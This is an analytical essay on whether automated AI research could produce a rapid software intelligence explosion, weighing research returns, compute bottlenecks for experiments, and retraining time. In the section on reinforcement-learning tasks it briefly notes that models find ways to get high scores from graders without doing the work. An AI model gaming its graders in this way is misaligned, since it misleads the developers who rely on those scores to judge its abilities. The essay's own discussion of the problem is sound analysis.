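"AI progress" here includes progress from more hardware, so three years of it equals six years of software progress. Davidson and Houlden equate those three years of AI progress with a thousand-fold gain in effective compute. By Greenblatt's conversion, that gain is probably enough for strong superintelligence if the AIs start out as good as the best human researchers. In this simulation, however, they start out only as good as the company's own staff.

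Davidson and Houlden expect AI progress to average over 3 times its recent pace for a year, and possibly over 10 times. They don't expect 30 times, because thirty years of progress in one year would require either 30 orders of magnitude of improvement or a completely different approach to AI.

They also tried a version in which AI takes over research gradually, over five years. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%, while the chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed. This version starts earlier, when r is higher and the limit is further away, which probably explains the rise.

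These percentages depend on guesses, and Davidson and Houlden say they put little faith in the exact numbers. The simulation also assumes that the company never pauses to check whether its new AIs are safe, and that extra labour can always make up for missing experiments at the same rate. Many economists and AI researchers doubt the second assumption.

### Why progress would not become infinite

If r is above 1 and software has no limit, the equation reaches infinity at a definite date, after 11 months in the worked example with r = 1.2. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes this result literally. He compares the equation with exponential growth, which often describes the start of a process well even though the process later levels off.

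He also shows that the infinity depends on the exact form of the equation. Economists usually assume that the speed of improvement is proportional to some power of S. If it were proportional to S × log S instead, growth would always be faster than exponential but would not reach infinity at any finite date. Eth and Davidson defend the usual form by pointing to solar panels and transistors, whose costs fell by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled. But this evidence comes from production rather than research, and even an equation that fits past data well could fail after a further million-fold improvement.

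Ord thinks the most important quantity is the generation time, which is how long an AI takes to build its successor. If every generation takes two months, AI can't become infinitely capable in a finite time, however large each improvement is. The generation time would have to shrink towards zero for that to happen. He expects faster-than-exponential progress to end when developers can no longer shorten the generation time.

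This is a good argument against a literal singularity, but strong superintelligence needs only a finite improvement. The argument is stronger against the first steps of the worked example, where software doubles every 11 days. Companies now take much longer than that to train a new model, so each generation would have to combine several doublings.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues examine whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration, before full automation and with no growth in staff or compute.

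They measure ability with Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which one extra point takes roughly 15% more effective compute. They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithms and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. So an AI that is one point better must raise research productivity by at least 15% to produce the next point any sooner. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

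Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain since early 2025 is about 9% per point. Their estimate uses a speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff, which is probably too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

Their conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the estimated 9% already exceeds it.

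They also warn that an acceleration could be temporary. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. As that step's compute use falls toward zero, training becomes up to twice as efficient, and then progress stops until someone improves the other step. They call such episodes "growth spurts". An acceleration measured early on may therefore not last, since AIs will probably improve the parts of training that are easiest to test before the others.

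### Doing more tasks, and doing them with less compute

Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that r combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much AI gets done per unit of compute on the tasks it can do.

In the usual equation, many weak researchers can substitute for one strong one. Taken literally, this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead assumes that research consists of many different tasks, all necessary.

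If only efficiency improves, the AIs finish their tasks almost at once and the company waits for people to do the rest. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, an AI that could do half the tasks would raise research output at most sixfold, even with unlimited compute, and one that could do 90% would raise it at most about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the company must spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. An explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough, and each has its own version of r that must be above 1.

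Tadepalli estimates that AI gets about 2.5 times as much done per unit of compute each year, while the research staff of leading companies grows by a factor of about 2.4. The ratio of these growth rates gives an r of 1.07, barely above the dividing line of 1.

The estimate for capability starts from tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. This task length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. Judging by the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. The resulting estimate of r is 3.45.

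Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published range of evidence:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both improve fast enough, so there is an explosion | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate one. A more reliable finding is that efficiency is the more likely limit, as it had the lower r in 80% of the simulations. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

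Efficiency is also where estimates vary most. The compute needed to run an AI at a given score on a science test has fallen about 3.2-fold a year. Estimates from training language models and image recognition systems are around 2.5-fold a year. But counting only the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found to work equally well at any scale, the gain is about 9% a year, and r for efficiency would be only 0.1. The 9% figure leaves out better data and is probably far too low for gains in the compute needed to run an AI, but it shows how heavily the answer depends on whether algorithms keep improving on fixed hardware.

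Tadepalli's model includes only inference compute, which runs the AI researchers. It leaves out the compute for experiments and for training new models, and a shortage of either could prevent an explosion that the model allows. On the other hand, it treats an AI with better judgement than any human about which ideas to pursue as just a more efficient AI. It also assumes that people always keep some of the tasks, so it doesn't cover what happens after full automation.

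### Growing hardware

Companies will keep adding chips after AGI. Eth and Davidson think this makes an explosion more likely than their analysis of fixed hardware suggests.

But in these models, steady hardware growth can't determine whether an explosion happens. The growth rate of effective compute is the growth rate of hardware plus that of software efficiency, and in an explosion that sum has to keep rising. Hardware that grows 2.6-fold every year adds the same amount to the sum each year, so any increase in the sum must come from software.

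More chips would also allow more experiments and more AI researchers, which would help find better algorithms. But if r is below 1, this only keeps software progress at a steady rate instead of letting it fade. Hardware could contribute to an explosion if its growth kept accelerating, perhaps because AIs were designing and building chips faster and faster, but that would take much longer than improving software.

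Steady hardware growth would still shorten the delay. Suppose hardware grows 2.6-fold a year in the worked example, and the company splits the new chips between experiments and AI researchers in the same proportions as before. At r = 1.2, the first 20 doublings take about 5 months instead of 5.5. At r = 0.7, they take about 14 months instead of 20, and 40 doublings take about three and a half years instead of eleven and a half. In that case software settles into a steady pace rather than an explosion, doubling about every two months, compared with the three months that Davidson and Houlden assume for recent years.

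## Whether research can advance without more compute for experiments

Davidson and Houlden's simulation assumes extra AI researchers can always make up for missing experiments. According to argument (b), they can't, because research needs experiments, which need chips.

The company with 600,000 copies of an AGI would have 3.5 million H100e for experiments. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips could run about 25 experiments a day, each 1% of the size of GPT-6 Astra's training run. If a thousand human researchers took turns, each would get one experiment every 40 days, while each of the 600,000 AIs would get one every 66 years. Even if the AIs shrank the experiments to a ten-thousandth of the size of Astra's training run, each would wait about eight months.

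The AIs could waste less compute on experiments than people do. But sceptics, as Forethought summarises their view, think a company can remove that waste only once. After that, they argue, more AIs add little, and each new discovery takes more experiments than the last.

### How a fixed input can cap the speed of research

Economists describe this kind of limit with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

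Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and α is the weight of compute. Y, K and L all equal 1 today. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements, like bicycle frames and wheels, if it is below 1.

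For complements, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. The pace of progress then approaches α^(1/ρ) and can never exceed it. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, the cap is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times today's pace. The table gives the speed-up with equal weights and no new compute:

| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
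| 0.50 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

Davidson and Houlden's simulation uses the last row. The cap also depends on the weights. At ρ = −0.4, it falls to 2.8 if compute has two-thirds of the weight and rises to 15.6 if compute has one-third.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) argue in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if research speed has a cap, a larger workforce adds nothing once research reaches it. Progress then accelerates only if ideas become easier to find over time. If ideas did become easier to find, human researchers could set off an intelligence explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

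A cap on research speed can still leave room for a lot of progress, and the height of the cap matters much more than whether there is one. In the worked example with r = 1.2, each doubling of software makes the next one take 19% longer, but the larger workforce more than makes up for this. Once research reaches the cap, a larger workforce can no longer speed it up, so each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. Even if research reached its top speed on the first day, 20 doublings would take about seven years with a cap of 5.7, compared with five and a half months in the original example. Under the same assumption, they would take about 15 months with a cap of 32 and five months with a cap of 100.

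### The comparison with manufacturing

The best-known argument for a low cap comes from Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Erdil and Barnett. They had no estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so they used Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Erdil and Barnett say this is low enough for a software explosion to fizzle out before efficiency has improved tenfold.

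An elasticity of 0.7 gives a ρ of −0.43 and a cap of 5.0. Forethought rounds ρ to −0.4, which raises the cap to 5.7. Davidson, who wrote Forethought's reply, could not tell where the tenfold figure came from. In the worked example, a company at the 5.7 cap would get almost ten doublings of software in its first year, or roughly a 28-fold gain in training efficiency. That would be very fast but well short of a thousand-fold gain, and later years would be slower.

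Erdil and Barnett offer two other pieces of evidence:

- Among the fields of software that Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress. Each grew 3 to 4 times a year. This suggests that experiments help, but as they admit, it can't tell us whether labour could have replaced them.
- Programming tools and laboratory equipment have automated large parts of research without causing an explosion. But people still had to do the rest of the work, and after full automation they would not.

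They concede that the evidence is poor and that the elasticity in AI research could be 1 or more. They conclude that a software explosion should count as unlikely until someone finds better evidence.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* had already warned that a model in which progress depends only on researchers overstates the case for an explosion if experiments matter too. Its estimate of r for computer chess, about 0.8, rests on its best data, which measure research effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes to the chess program Stockfish. The estimate therefore measures the returns to experiments, and it doesn't show what more programmers would have achieved with the same number of tests.

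### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper over those years, while researchers did not. If compute can easily replace researchers, a company should have bought far more compute per employee as the price fell. If the company needs the two in fixed proportions, its compute per employee should hardly have changed in response.

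Their first calculation compares research compute per employee with wages relative to the price of compute. It gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that when compute became 1% cheaper relative to wages, companies used about 2.6% more of it per employee. At that elasticity, compute and labor are strong substitutes, so a fixed supply of compute would not cap the pace of research.

The second calculation counts experiments of near-frontier size instead of raw compute. If the largest models grow tenfold, an experiment at 1% of their size needs ten times as much compute. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than the cost of a researcher, yet companies did not replace experiments with people. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers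 contribute nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grows.

The second calculation assumes that small experiments lose their value as the largest models grow. It also assumes that researchers can extrapolate from small runs to large ones but never get better at it. AIs that extrapolated better than people could learn more from small runs, so they could in effect do more experiments with the same compute.

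Both results rest on 27 data points, each for one company in one year, and much of the data is guesswork. Staff numbers include people who do no research, and some wages come from job advertisements and Glassdoor, a website where employees report their pay. The worst gap is in research compute. Whitfill and Wu assume that every company spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in every year, a ratio that The Information, a technology news site, reported for OpenAI in 2024.

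That fixes by assumption the number of near-frontier experiments, which is the quantity the second calculation is about. Whitfill and Wu admit that the result could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed. Because they calculate research compute from training compute, training compute also appears on both sides of the second equation, so the equation would fit the data closely even if the theory were wrong.

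Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with different data:

| Data | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the last row changes the answer to the first question. That row treats better algorithms as a further fall in the price of compute, which changes the estimate from strong substitutes to weak complements. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 implies a cap of roughly 300, which is too high to matter much in the first year.

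The estimates therefore range from no cap to no speed-up, depending on what counts as an experiment. No better estimate seems to have replaced them. In October 2026, Tadepalli still cited Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that experiments "could" be a strong complement to labour.

### Compute matters even without a cap

At an elasticity of exactly 1, unlimited labour gives unlimited speed, but a shortage of compute still weakens the feedback loop. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of what AI companies spend on research. If each input's share of spending reflects its importance, labour has a weight of one-third, and doubling the workforce with the same compute raises research effort by 26%.

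On fixed hardware, this divides r by three. Their estimate of 1.9 for language models becomes about 0.6, and they say all their estimates fall below 1. Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller reduction, from 4 to 3, when they allowed for experiment compute that stops growing.

The two-thirds figure assumes competitive markets, in which a company spends on each input in proportion to what that input contributes. Nvidia's large profits and the intense competition for a few famous researchers make that assumption doubtful. Still, the figure shows that rejecting a hard cap is not enough to establish an intelligence explosion.

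### Can AIs get more out of the same chips?

Davidson makes several replies to the argument for a low cap. First, the manufacturing estimates come from factories where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, while AI could multiply research labour by a thousand or more. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Studies of longer periods find elasticities closer to 1, perhaps because companies eventually invent production methods that suit whatever they have plenty of. A factory may need years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AIs could reorganise their research within days or weeks.

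These are good reasons to distrust 0.7. They aren't enough to show that the true number is higher, because AIs would also have to use the same chips to test a new way of doing research.

Davidson also replies that AIs could learn from smaller experiments. The record on this is mixed, because some algorithms work much better at large scale, and Kaplan's rule was wrong partly because it relied on small models. AIs could reduce the risk of being misled by testing each idea at many sizes and measuring the trend. Davidson adds that the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total stock of chips. If such experiments were essential, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This is decent evidence about the world as a whole, but a single company that increased its research budget along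 with its training runs might have run as many near-frontier experiments as ever.

A stronger reply is that AIs could choose experiments better. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current and former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best person instead of its median one. The median answer was about six times, and about three times from better judgement alone. Needing a third as many experiments to make the same discovery has the same effect as tripling the compute. In the formula, better judgement raises K as well as L, so the cap rises too.

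Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimated what AIs could gain merely by being excellent programmers:

| Improvement | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Giving most of the chips to the most urgent project | 1.5–3× |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2–2× |
| Catching bugs and stopping failed runs early | 1.2–2× |
| Testing more things in each experiment | 1.1–1.5× |
| Sharing the same blind spots | 0.8–1× |

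Together these come to about 5.8 times. When they used the same method for AIs as good as the best human researchers, they got 417 times, which they thought was too high, so they settled on 25. Lists like this are easy to inflate because they can count the same saving twice. For example, the chips saved by stopping a bad run early would also be saved by never starting it.

Davidson also argues that only one route to better AI has to work. If AIs can't run enough training experiments, they could write better training data or scaffolding instead. Scaffolding is the more convincing example because it can be tested on an existing model, while testing new data requires training a model on it.

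Finally, Davidson thinks a low cap has absurd consequences. At ρ = −0.4, trillions of superintelligent researchers would progress less than six times as fast as today's staff. He considers any cap below 10 implausible and doubts caps below 30.

One reader supported him by imagining a company with all of OpenAI's chips, but whose employees think a tenth as fast and are no better than OpenAI's median employee. The reader argued that this company would surely make progress much more slowly, perhaps ten times more slowly, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of faster and better researchers ended just above the level of the people OpenAI happens to employ. Davidson replied that the slow company would have idle chips and no reason to ask for more, whereas real researchers constantly want more compute. So the benefits could in fact end near that level, but the thought experiment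 still makes a cap as low as 5.7 hard to believe.

Davidson guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. He expects the exact value of ρ to matter little until AI labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. He seems to underestimate how soon it matters, because with a thousand times the labour, the formula already gives a speed-up of 10 if ρ is −0.2 and 32 if ρ is 0.

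### Cheaper experiments

Greenblatt points out that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. Suppose an improvement halves the compute needed both to run an AI and to test a new idea. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers and experiments. Research effort doubles regardless of the elasticity, and the cap rises as software improves. If this held for all experiments, argument (b) would be much weaker.

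Greenblatt expects the saving in compute to be about proportional for experiments that run an existing model or train it a little further. He expects a smaller saving for experiments that train a new model from scratch, so those would have to shrink relative to the largest models. He considers this a real problem, but not one that would prevent several orders of magnitude of progress.

Whitfill and Wu's second calculation is stricter because it scales experiments with the size of the company's best model. Suppose training becomes ten times as efficient. The company could now run 250 of its old experiments a day instead of 25. But it would also use the new algorithms to train a better model, and an experiment at 1% of that model's size would take as many FLOP as an experiment did before. The company could therefore still run only 25 of these new experiments a day.

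A company could avoid large experiments for a while by reducing the compute needed to run AIs of the same ability, which would give it a larger workforce. To reach strong superintelligence, it would probably have to train more capable models eventually, and some large experiments would then become necessary again.

On fixed hardware, though, large experiments would stop needing more compute each year. In the past, an experiment that used 1% as much compute as the largest training run might have used only 0.25% as much as the largest run a year later. If training runs stopped growing, the company could still run its 25 experiments a day, and results from last year's experiments would stay relevant for longer. Even if experiments and labour were perfect complements, research would continue at roughly its present pace and slow gradually.

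### What researchers expect

Kokotajlo and Lifland collected informal estimates from people who do this work. In a Twitter poll with 185 replies, the median answer was that ten times as much compute would speed up research by a factor of between 1.2 and 2. Six AI safety researchers gave a median factor of 1.18. The same six thought that having only a tenth of their compute would slow them to 60% of their current pace.

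Safety research often needs less compute than work on the largest models, so Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that researchers at leading companies would progress at 40% of their usual pace if their compute were cut. They extended this guess to a thirtyfold cut and got 22%. An employee who thinks 30 times as fast has a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of thought, so progress would be 30 × 0.22, or about 7 times as fast.

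The six safety researchers expected to lose a lot from a cut in compute and gain little from an increase, as they would if compute and labour were complements. Their answers fit a ρ of about −0.6, a stronger bottleneck than in manufacturing. But the fit also gives compute a weight of only an eighth, so unlimited labour could still speed up their research about 37-fold. Six people are too few to settle the matter, but their answers show how much the cap of 5.7 depends on giving compute and labour equal weights.

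The five AI researchers imagined the same 900-fold increase in labour that Davidson and Houlden assume, and their answers implied a tenfold speed-up in software progress. With equal weights, the formula gives a tenfold speed-up at ρ = −0.2, the pessimistic end of Davidson's range. At ρ = −0.4, the speed-up could never exceed 5.7, however much labour increased. But the researchers' individual answers, which were about AI progress as a whole, ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace.

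Researchers don't agree that compute is their main constraint. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers, and more of them said talent limited their choice of projects than said compute did. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reports that the leading companies are constrained by compute for experiments, not by a shortage of researchers. The second account is more relevant here, because those companies are the most likely to build AGI and because abundant AI labour would make talent less scarce everywhere.

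### Lambert: research is messier than the models suggest

Nathan Lambert, who helped to train the open language model Tülu 3, doubts that researchers could make up for missing experiments by planning. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, he describes model development as poking around in data, building intuitions and launching large training runs on a hunch. While working on Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved the model's mathematics. He calls this a lucky find that they could not have reached by steady optimisation.

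If many discoveries are lucky, the number of attempts matters a great deal, and careful thought can replace fewer of them. Lambert's account therefore supports argument (b), and it is better evidence than the manufacturing data because it comes from the relevant field. Lambert also thinks a self-sustaining loop is unlikely because progress has depended so closely on growing compute.

Some of his other objections apply mainly to the AIs of 2025. He expected them to be good at improving narrow metrics and poor at the judgement that a project like GPT-3 required. An AGI might have the same weakness at first, but an AI that could do all the work of a company's researchers would not.

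Lambert also doubts that companies would let AI researchers freely use billions of dollars' worth of compute. Every leading company is short of chips, and most of its research compute goes to fairly predictable gains for the next model. This reluctance could slow progress in the first months after AGI, when managers have little evidence about whose ideas are better. It would matter less once the AIs' experiments were clearly succeeding more often than the staff's.

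Experiments could test much of this directly. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how many useful algorithms each group finds. They also suggest checking how often improvements found in small training runs still help in large ones. The second test needs a run close in size to those used for the largest models, so only a few companies could do it in full.

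## From a better algorithm to a more capable model

Suppose a company's AI models, working as researchers, find a way to train models with a tenth of the compute. The discovery doesn't improve the models that made it, because a model's internal numbers normally stay fixed once its training ends. To benefit, the company has to train a new model with the new method and check that it works. Argument (c) is that this takes so long that strong superintelligence would come slowly even if the research went fast.

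### How long each step takes

Few developers publish a timeline of a training run. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives one for an open language model with 32 billion parameters, which took about 56 days to train on up to 1,024 H100 chips. Pretraining took 47 days and post-training took nine. The final reinforcement learning runs took about five of those nine days and lost at least a day to technical faults.

Leading models take longer. OpenAI needed 90 to 100 days to train the original GPT-4, and Epoch AI estimates that the training runs of leading models have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It also calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little sense, because a company could start later with better algorithms and chips and still have a better model by the same date. If efficiency grows at a continuous yearly rate g, a run that lasts L years and has to end on a given date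 delivers effective compute in proportion to:

L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips improve 1.35-fold, g is 1.4 and the best length is 8.6 months. Forethought's median guess is that algorithms would improve eight times as fast at the start of full automation. At that rate, with no improvement in chips, g would be 8.8 and the best length would be six weeks.

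Training takes months mainly because companies want the largest run they can get. They could already train much faster if they accepted smaller runs. Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month. If all its chips could work on a single run, that run would take a little over a day. The company with 7 million H100e could repeat GPT-6 Astra's training in about four days on half its chips, if it could link them.

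Reinforcement learning is harder to shorten, because the model has to finish its attempts at a task before it can learn from them. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* predicts that a single attempt will soon run to about half a million tokens. At 35 tokens a second, that takes about four hours. If training needed 300 updates and each had to wait for new attempts, it would take 50 days, however many chips the company had. Developers can reduce the wait by running fewer copies of the model on each rack, so that each copy generates tokens faster, or by starting new attempts before the old ones finish.

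The company also needs tasks to train on, each with a grader, which is a program or another AI that scores the attempts. Mechanize, which sells such tasks, describes one engineer spending a week on each (Reed, 2026, *The Goodhart Singularity*). For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use these tasks. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. Builders check the tasks repeatedly because models find ways to get a high score without doing the work. The tasks also can't be too hard or too easy. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time, and one would discard a task once the success rate reached about 70%. So a company needs harder tasks as its models improve.

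Testing comes last, and how long it takes depends largely on how careful the company is. If the model is only for internal use, the company may start using it before finishing all the tests.

### How many generations fit into six months?

Suppose pretraining takes 90 days, post-training 30 and testing 14, and each new model has to be ready before work on the next one starts. One generation then takes 134 days. In the first six months after AGI, the company would finish one new generation and get about a third of the way through a second.

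Now suppose that each generation uses algorithms four times as efficient as the last. The company could spend the whole gain on a more capable model. Or it could spend half of it on speed, by training for half as long and still using twice as much effective compute:

| Generation | Days of training | Days of testing | Finished on day | Effective compute compared with the first AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
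| 1 | 60 | 14 | 74 | 2× |
| 2 | 30 | 14 | 118 | 4× |
| 3 | 15 | 14 | 147 | 8× |
| 4 | 7.5 | 14 | 169 | 16× |

After six months, full-length runs would have given the company one new model, with four times the effective compute. Shorter runs have given it four new models, the last with 16 times the effective compute.

For this to work, research has to make training 256 times as efficient by day 147, when the fourth run starts. In the worked example with r = 1.2, that takes about 143 days, which roughly matches the schedule. The table optimistically assumes that the first fourfold gain is ready on the day AGI arrives.

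By the fourth generation, testing takes up two-thirds of the cycle. Even if training were instant, two weeks of testing per generation would allow only 13 generations in six months. A company in a hurry would be strongly tempted to cut the tests short.

### Retraining in Forethought's simulation

Forethought's main simulation assumes that the AI workforce improves as soon as the software does. In an appendix, Davidson and Houlden try a version in which the company has to train each generation from scratch. Whenever software progress becomes twice as fast, training has to take half as long, and the company uses one doubling of software to shorten it. If the pace doubles after every five doublings of software in the main simulation, it doubles after every six in this version.

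This makes little difference to the speed. If the first doubling takes 11 days, 20 doublings take 3.1 months instead of 2.7. The effect on the simulation's results is also small:

| Result | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of AI progress within one year | 56% | 57% |
| At least 10 years of AI progress within one year | 17% | 19% |
| At least 3 years of AI progress within four months | 41% | 41% |
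| At least 10 years of AI progress within four months | 12% | 14% |

Surprisingly, the extra obstacle makes fast progress slightly more likely, probably because the adjustment works in both directions. When progress starts to slow, the company can let its training runs get longer again, so progress slows more gradually.

The result shows that retraining needn't stop an acceleration that has already begun, but it is less informative about the first months. Davidson and Houlden say their estimate of the initial speed-up already allows for training time. But at that speed, software would double eight times during a 90-day training run, while the old model was still doing the research. Argument (c) is therefore strongest at the start, before the company has had time to shorten its runs.

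### AIs that think fast and learn slowly

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* gives a more pessimistic version of the argument. It predicts that AIs will automate the whole process of training new models. They would find something the current model does badly, write tasks and graders for it, and train the next model on them. Such AIs could eventually learn almost anything, so the post counts them as AGIs. But even if they thought 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people, they would learn a deep new skill only when the next model was ready.

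An AI running at 100 times human speed does 33 years of thinking in the four months before its successor arrives, all with the same skills. It can take notes, but on this view notes are a poor substitute for practice.

According to the post, automating the researchers' work doesn't shorten each cycle much, because people already spend much of it waiting for the computers. Smaller models would train faster, but even today's largest ones are probably not quite capable enough to learn all the skills of AI research. Chips that generate text faster would still have to perform the same number of operations. The post concludes that only far more hardware will make the cycle much faster.

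Better algorithms also reduce the number of operations training needs, so that conclusion goes too far. A company that makes training 16 times as efficient can shorten a 120-day run to about a week without new chips. The post is right only if algorithms improve very slowly once hardware stops growing.

There are also several ways to improve an AI without training a new one from scratch:

- **Updating an existing model.** After releasing Olmo 3, its developers continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and released the result as Olmo 3.1. This took about a ninth of the chip time that pretraining had. Such updates now matter a great deal. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training have begun to match and overtake pretraining in the compute they use. An update can't change the basic design of the network, though, so some discoveries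 would still have to wait for a new pretraining run.
- **Sharing what copies have written.** People have become far more capable over the last few thousand years with much the same brains, because each generation could use the books and tools of earlier ones. Genewein and colleagues expect AIs to do the same with programs, proofs and notes. One copy can write a tool in the morning, and the rest can be using it by the afternoon.
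- **Learning during use.** An AI that could safely change its own internal numbers as it worked wouldn't have to wait for a successor. Today's models can't do this well, partly because networks tend to forget old skills when they learn new ones.

Genewein and colleagues think that an AGI would be able to keep learning from its work. If they are right, the slow learners in the post do not yet meet their definition of AGI, and the slow-learning problem would already be largely solved by the time AGI arrived. The post's argument would then apply to the period before AGI, when AIs might do all of an AI company's research but still fail at ordinary jobs that require learning as they go.

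The post says that someone could invent an efficient way of learning during use at any time, but that slow-learning AIs probably wouldn't be much better than people at finding it. Its author added in the comments that the transformer took, in a sense, more than 60 years to invent. A reader replied that nobody could have used a transformer until computers were fast enough, just as nobody could have written Minecraft in the 1960s.

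The reader's argument is stronger. After AGI, researchers would have enough compute to test many new learning methods at a useful scale. Hundreds of thousands of AIs trained heavily on AI research would also seem to have a large advantage over a few thousand people, even if the AIs learned nothing new for months.

### Would faster AI research make AIs better at everything?

An AI could become superhuman at AI research but remain mediocre at running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow capabilities.

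In their model, algorithms keep accelerating if making them 1% better speeds up the discovery of further improvements by more than 1%. Broad capabilities accelerate only if the following sum is also greater than 1:

strength of the feedback loop + change in pass-through

Pass-through is how much broad capabilities gain when algorithms improve. Suppose that making algorithms 1% better speeds up discoveries by 1.2%, so the strength of the loop is 1.2, but also reduces pass-through by 0.3%. Adding the two effects gives 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Because this is below 1, broad capabilities improve more and more slowly even though algorithms improve faster and faster.

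Cunningham and colleagues think pass-through might fall because companies lack good data for many practical jobs. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. Progress would probably speed up in mathematics, much of programming and other work that a computer can check, while messier fields advanced slowly. However, narrow research might also produce a method that learns from very few examples during use, which could quickly broaden the progress.

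A narrow acceleration would therefore not be enough to produce strong superintelligence. The company could have an AI that designed training methods better than the whole field of machine learning and still have to wait for one that could develop drugs better than a drug company.

### Reed: no skill without practice

Reed argues that this wait could be long. In his view, AIs become good at what they get to practise, which is why a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe. He takes Mechanize's account of its work, with an engineer spending a week to fix one observed weakness, as a sign that companies are adding skills one training environment at a time. (An environment is the setting in which a model attempts its tasks, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program.)

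For most jobs, he says, the internet contains descriptions of the work but no record of anyone doing it. Programming is an exception, because the code is online. Training a model to manage a company from books about management is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. An algorithm that learns from fewer examples wouldn't help if there were no relevant examples.

Reed doubts that AIs in a data centre could create the missing practice for themselves. He thinks they couldn't tell whether a simulated election had taught them how to win a real one. Some of the information they needed wouldn't exist yet, since customers reveal what they want only when someone offers them a product. He compares this with the board game *Twilight Imperium*, where he spends weeks preparing a strategy that the other players make useless within minutes.

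AIs cut off from the world would then improve their test scores without becoming much better at real work. Reed calls this a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

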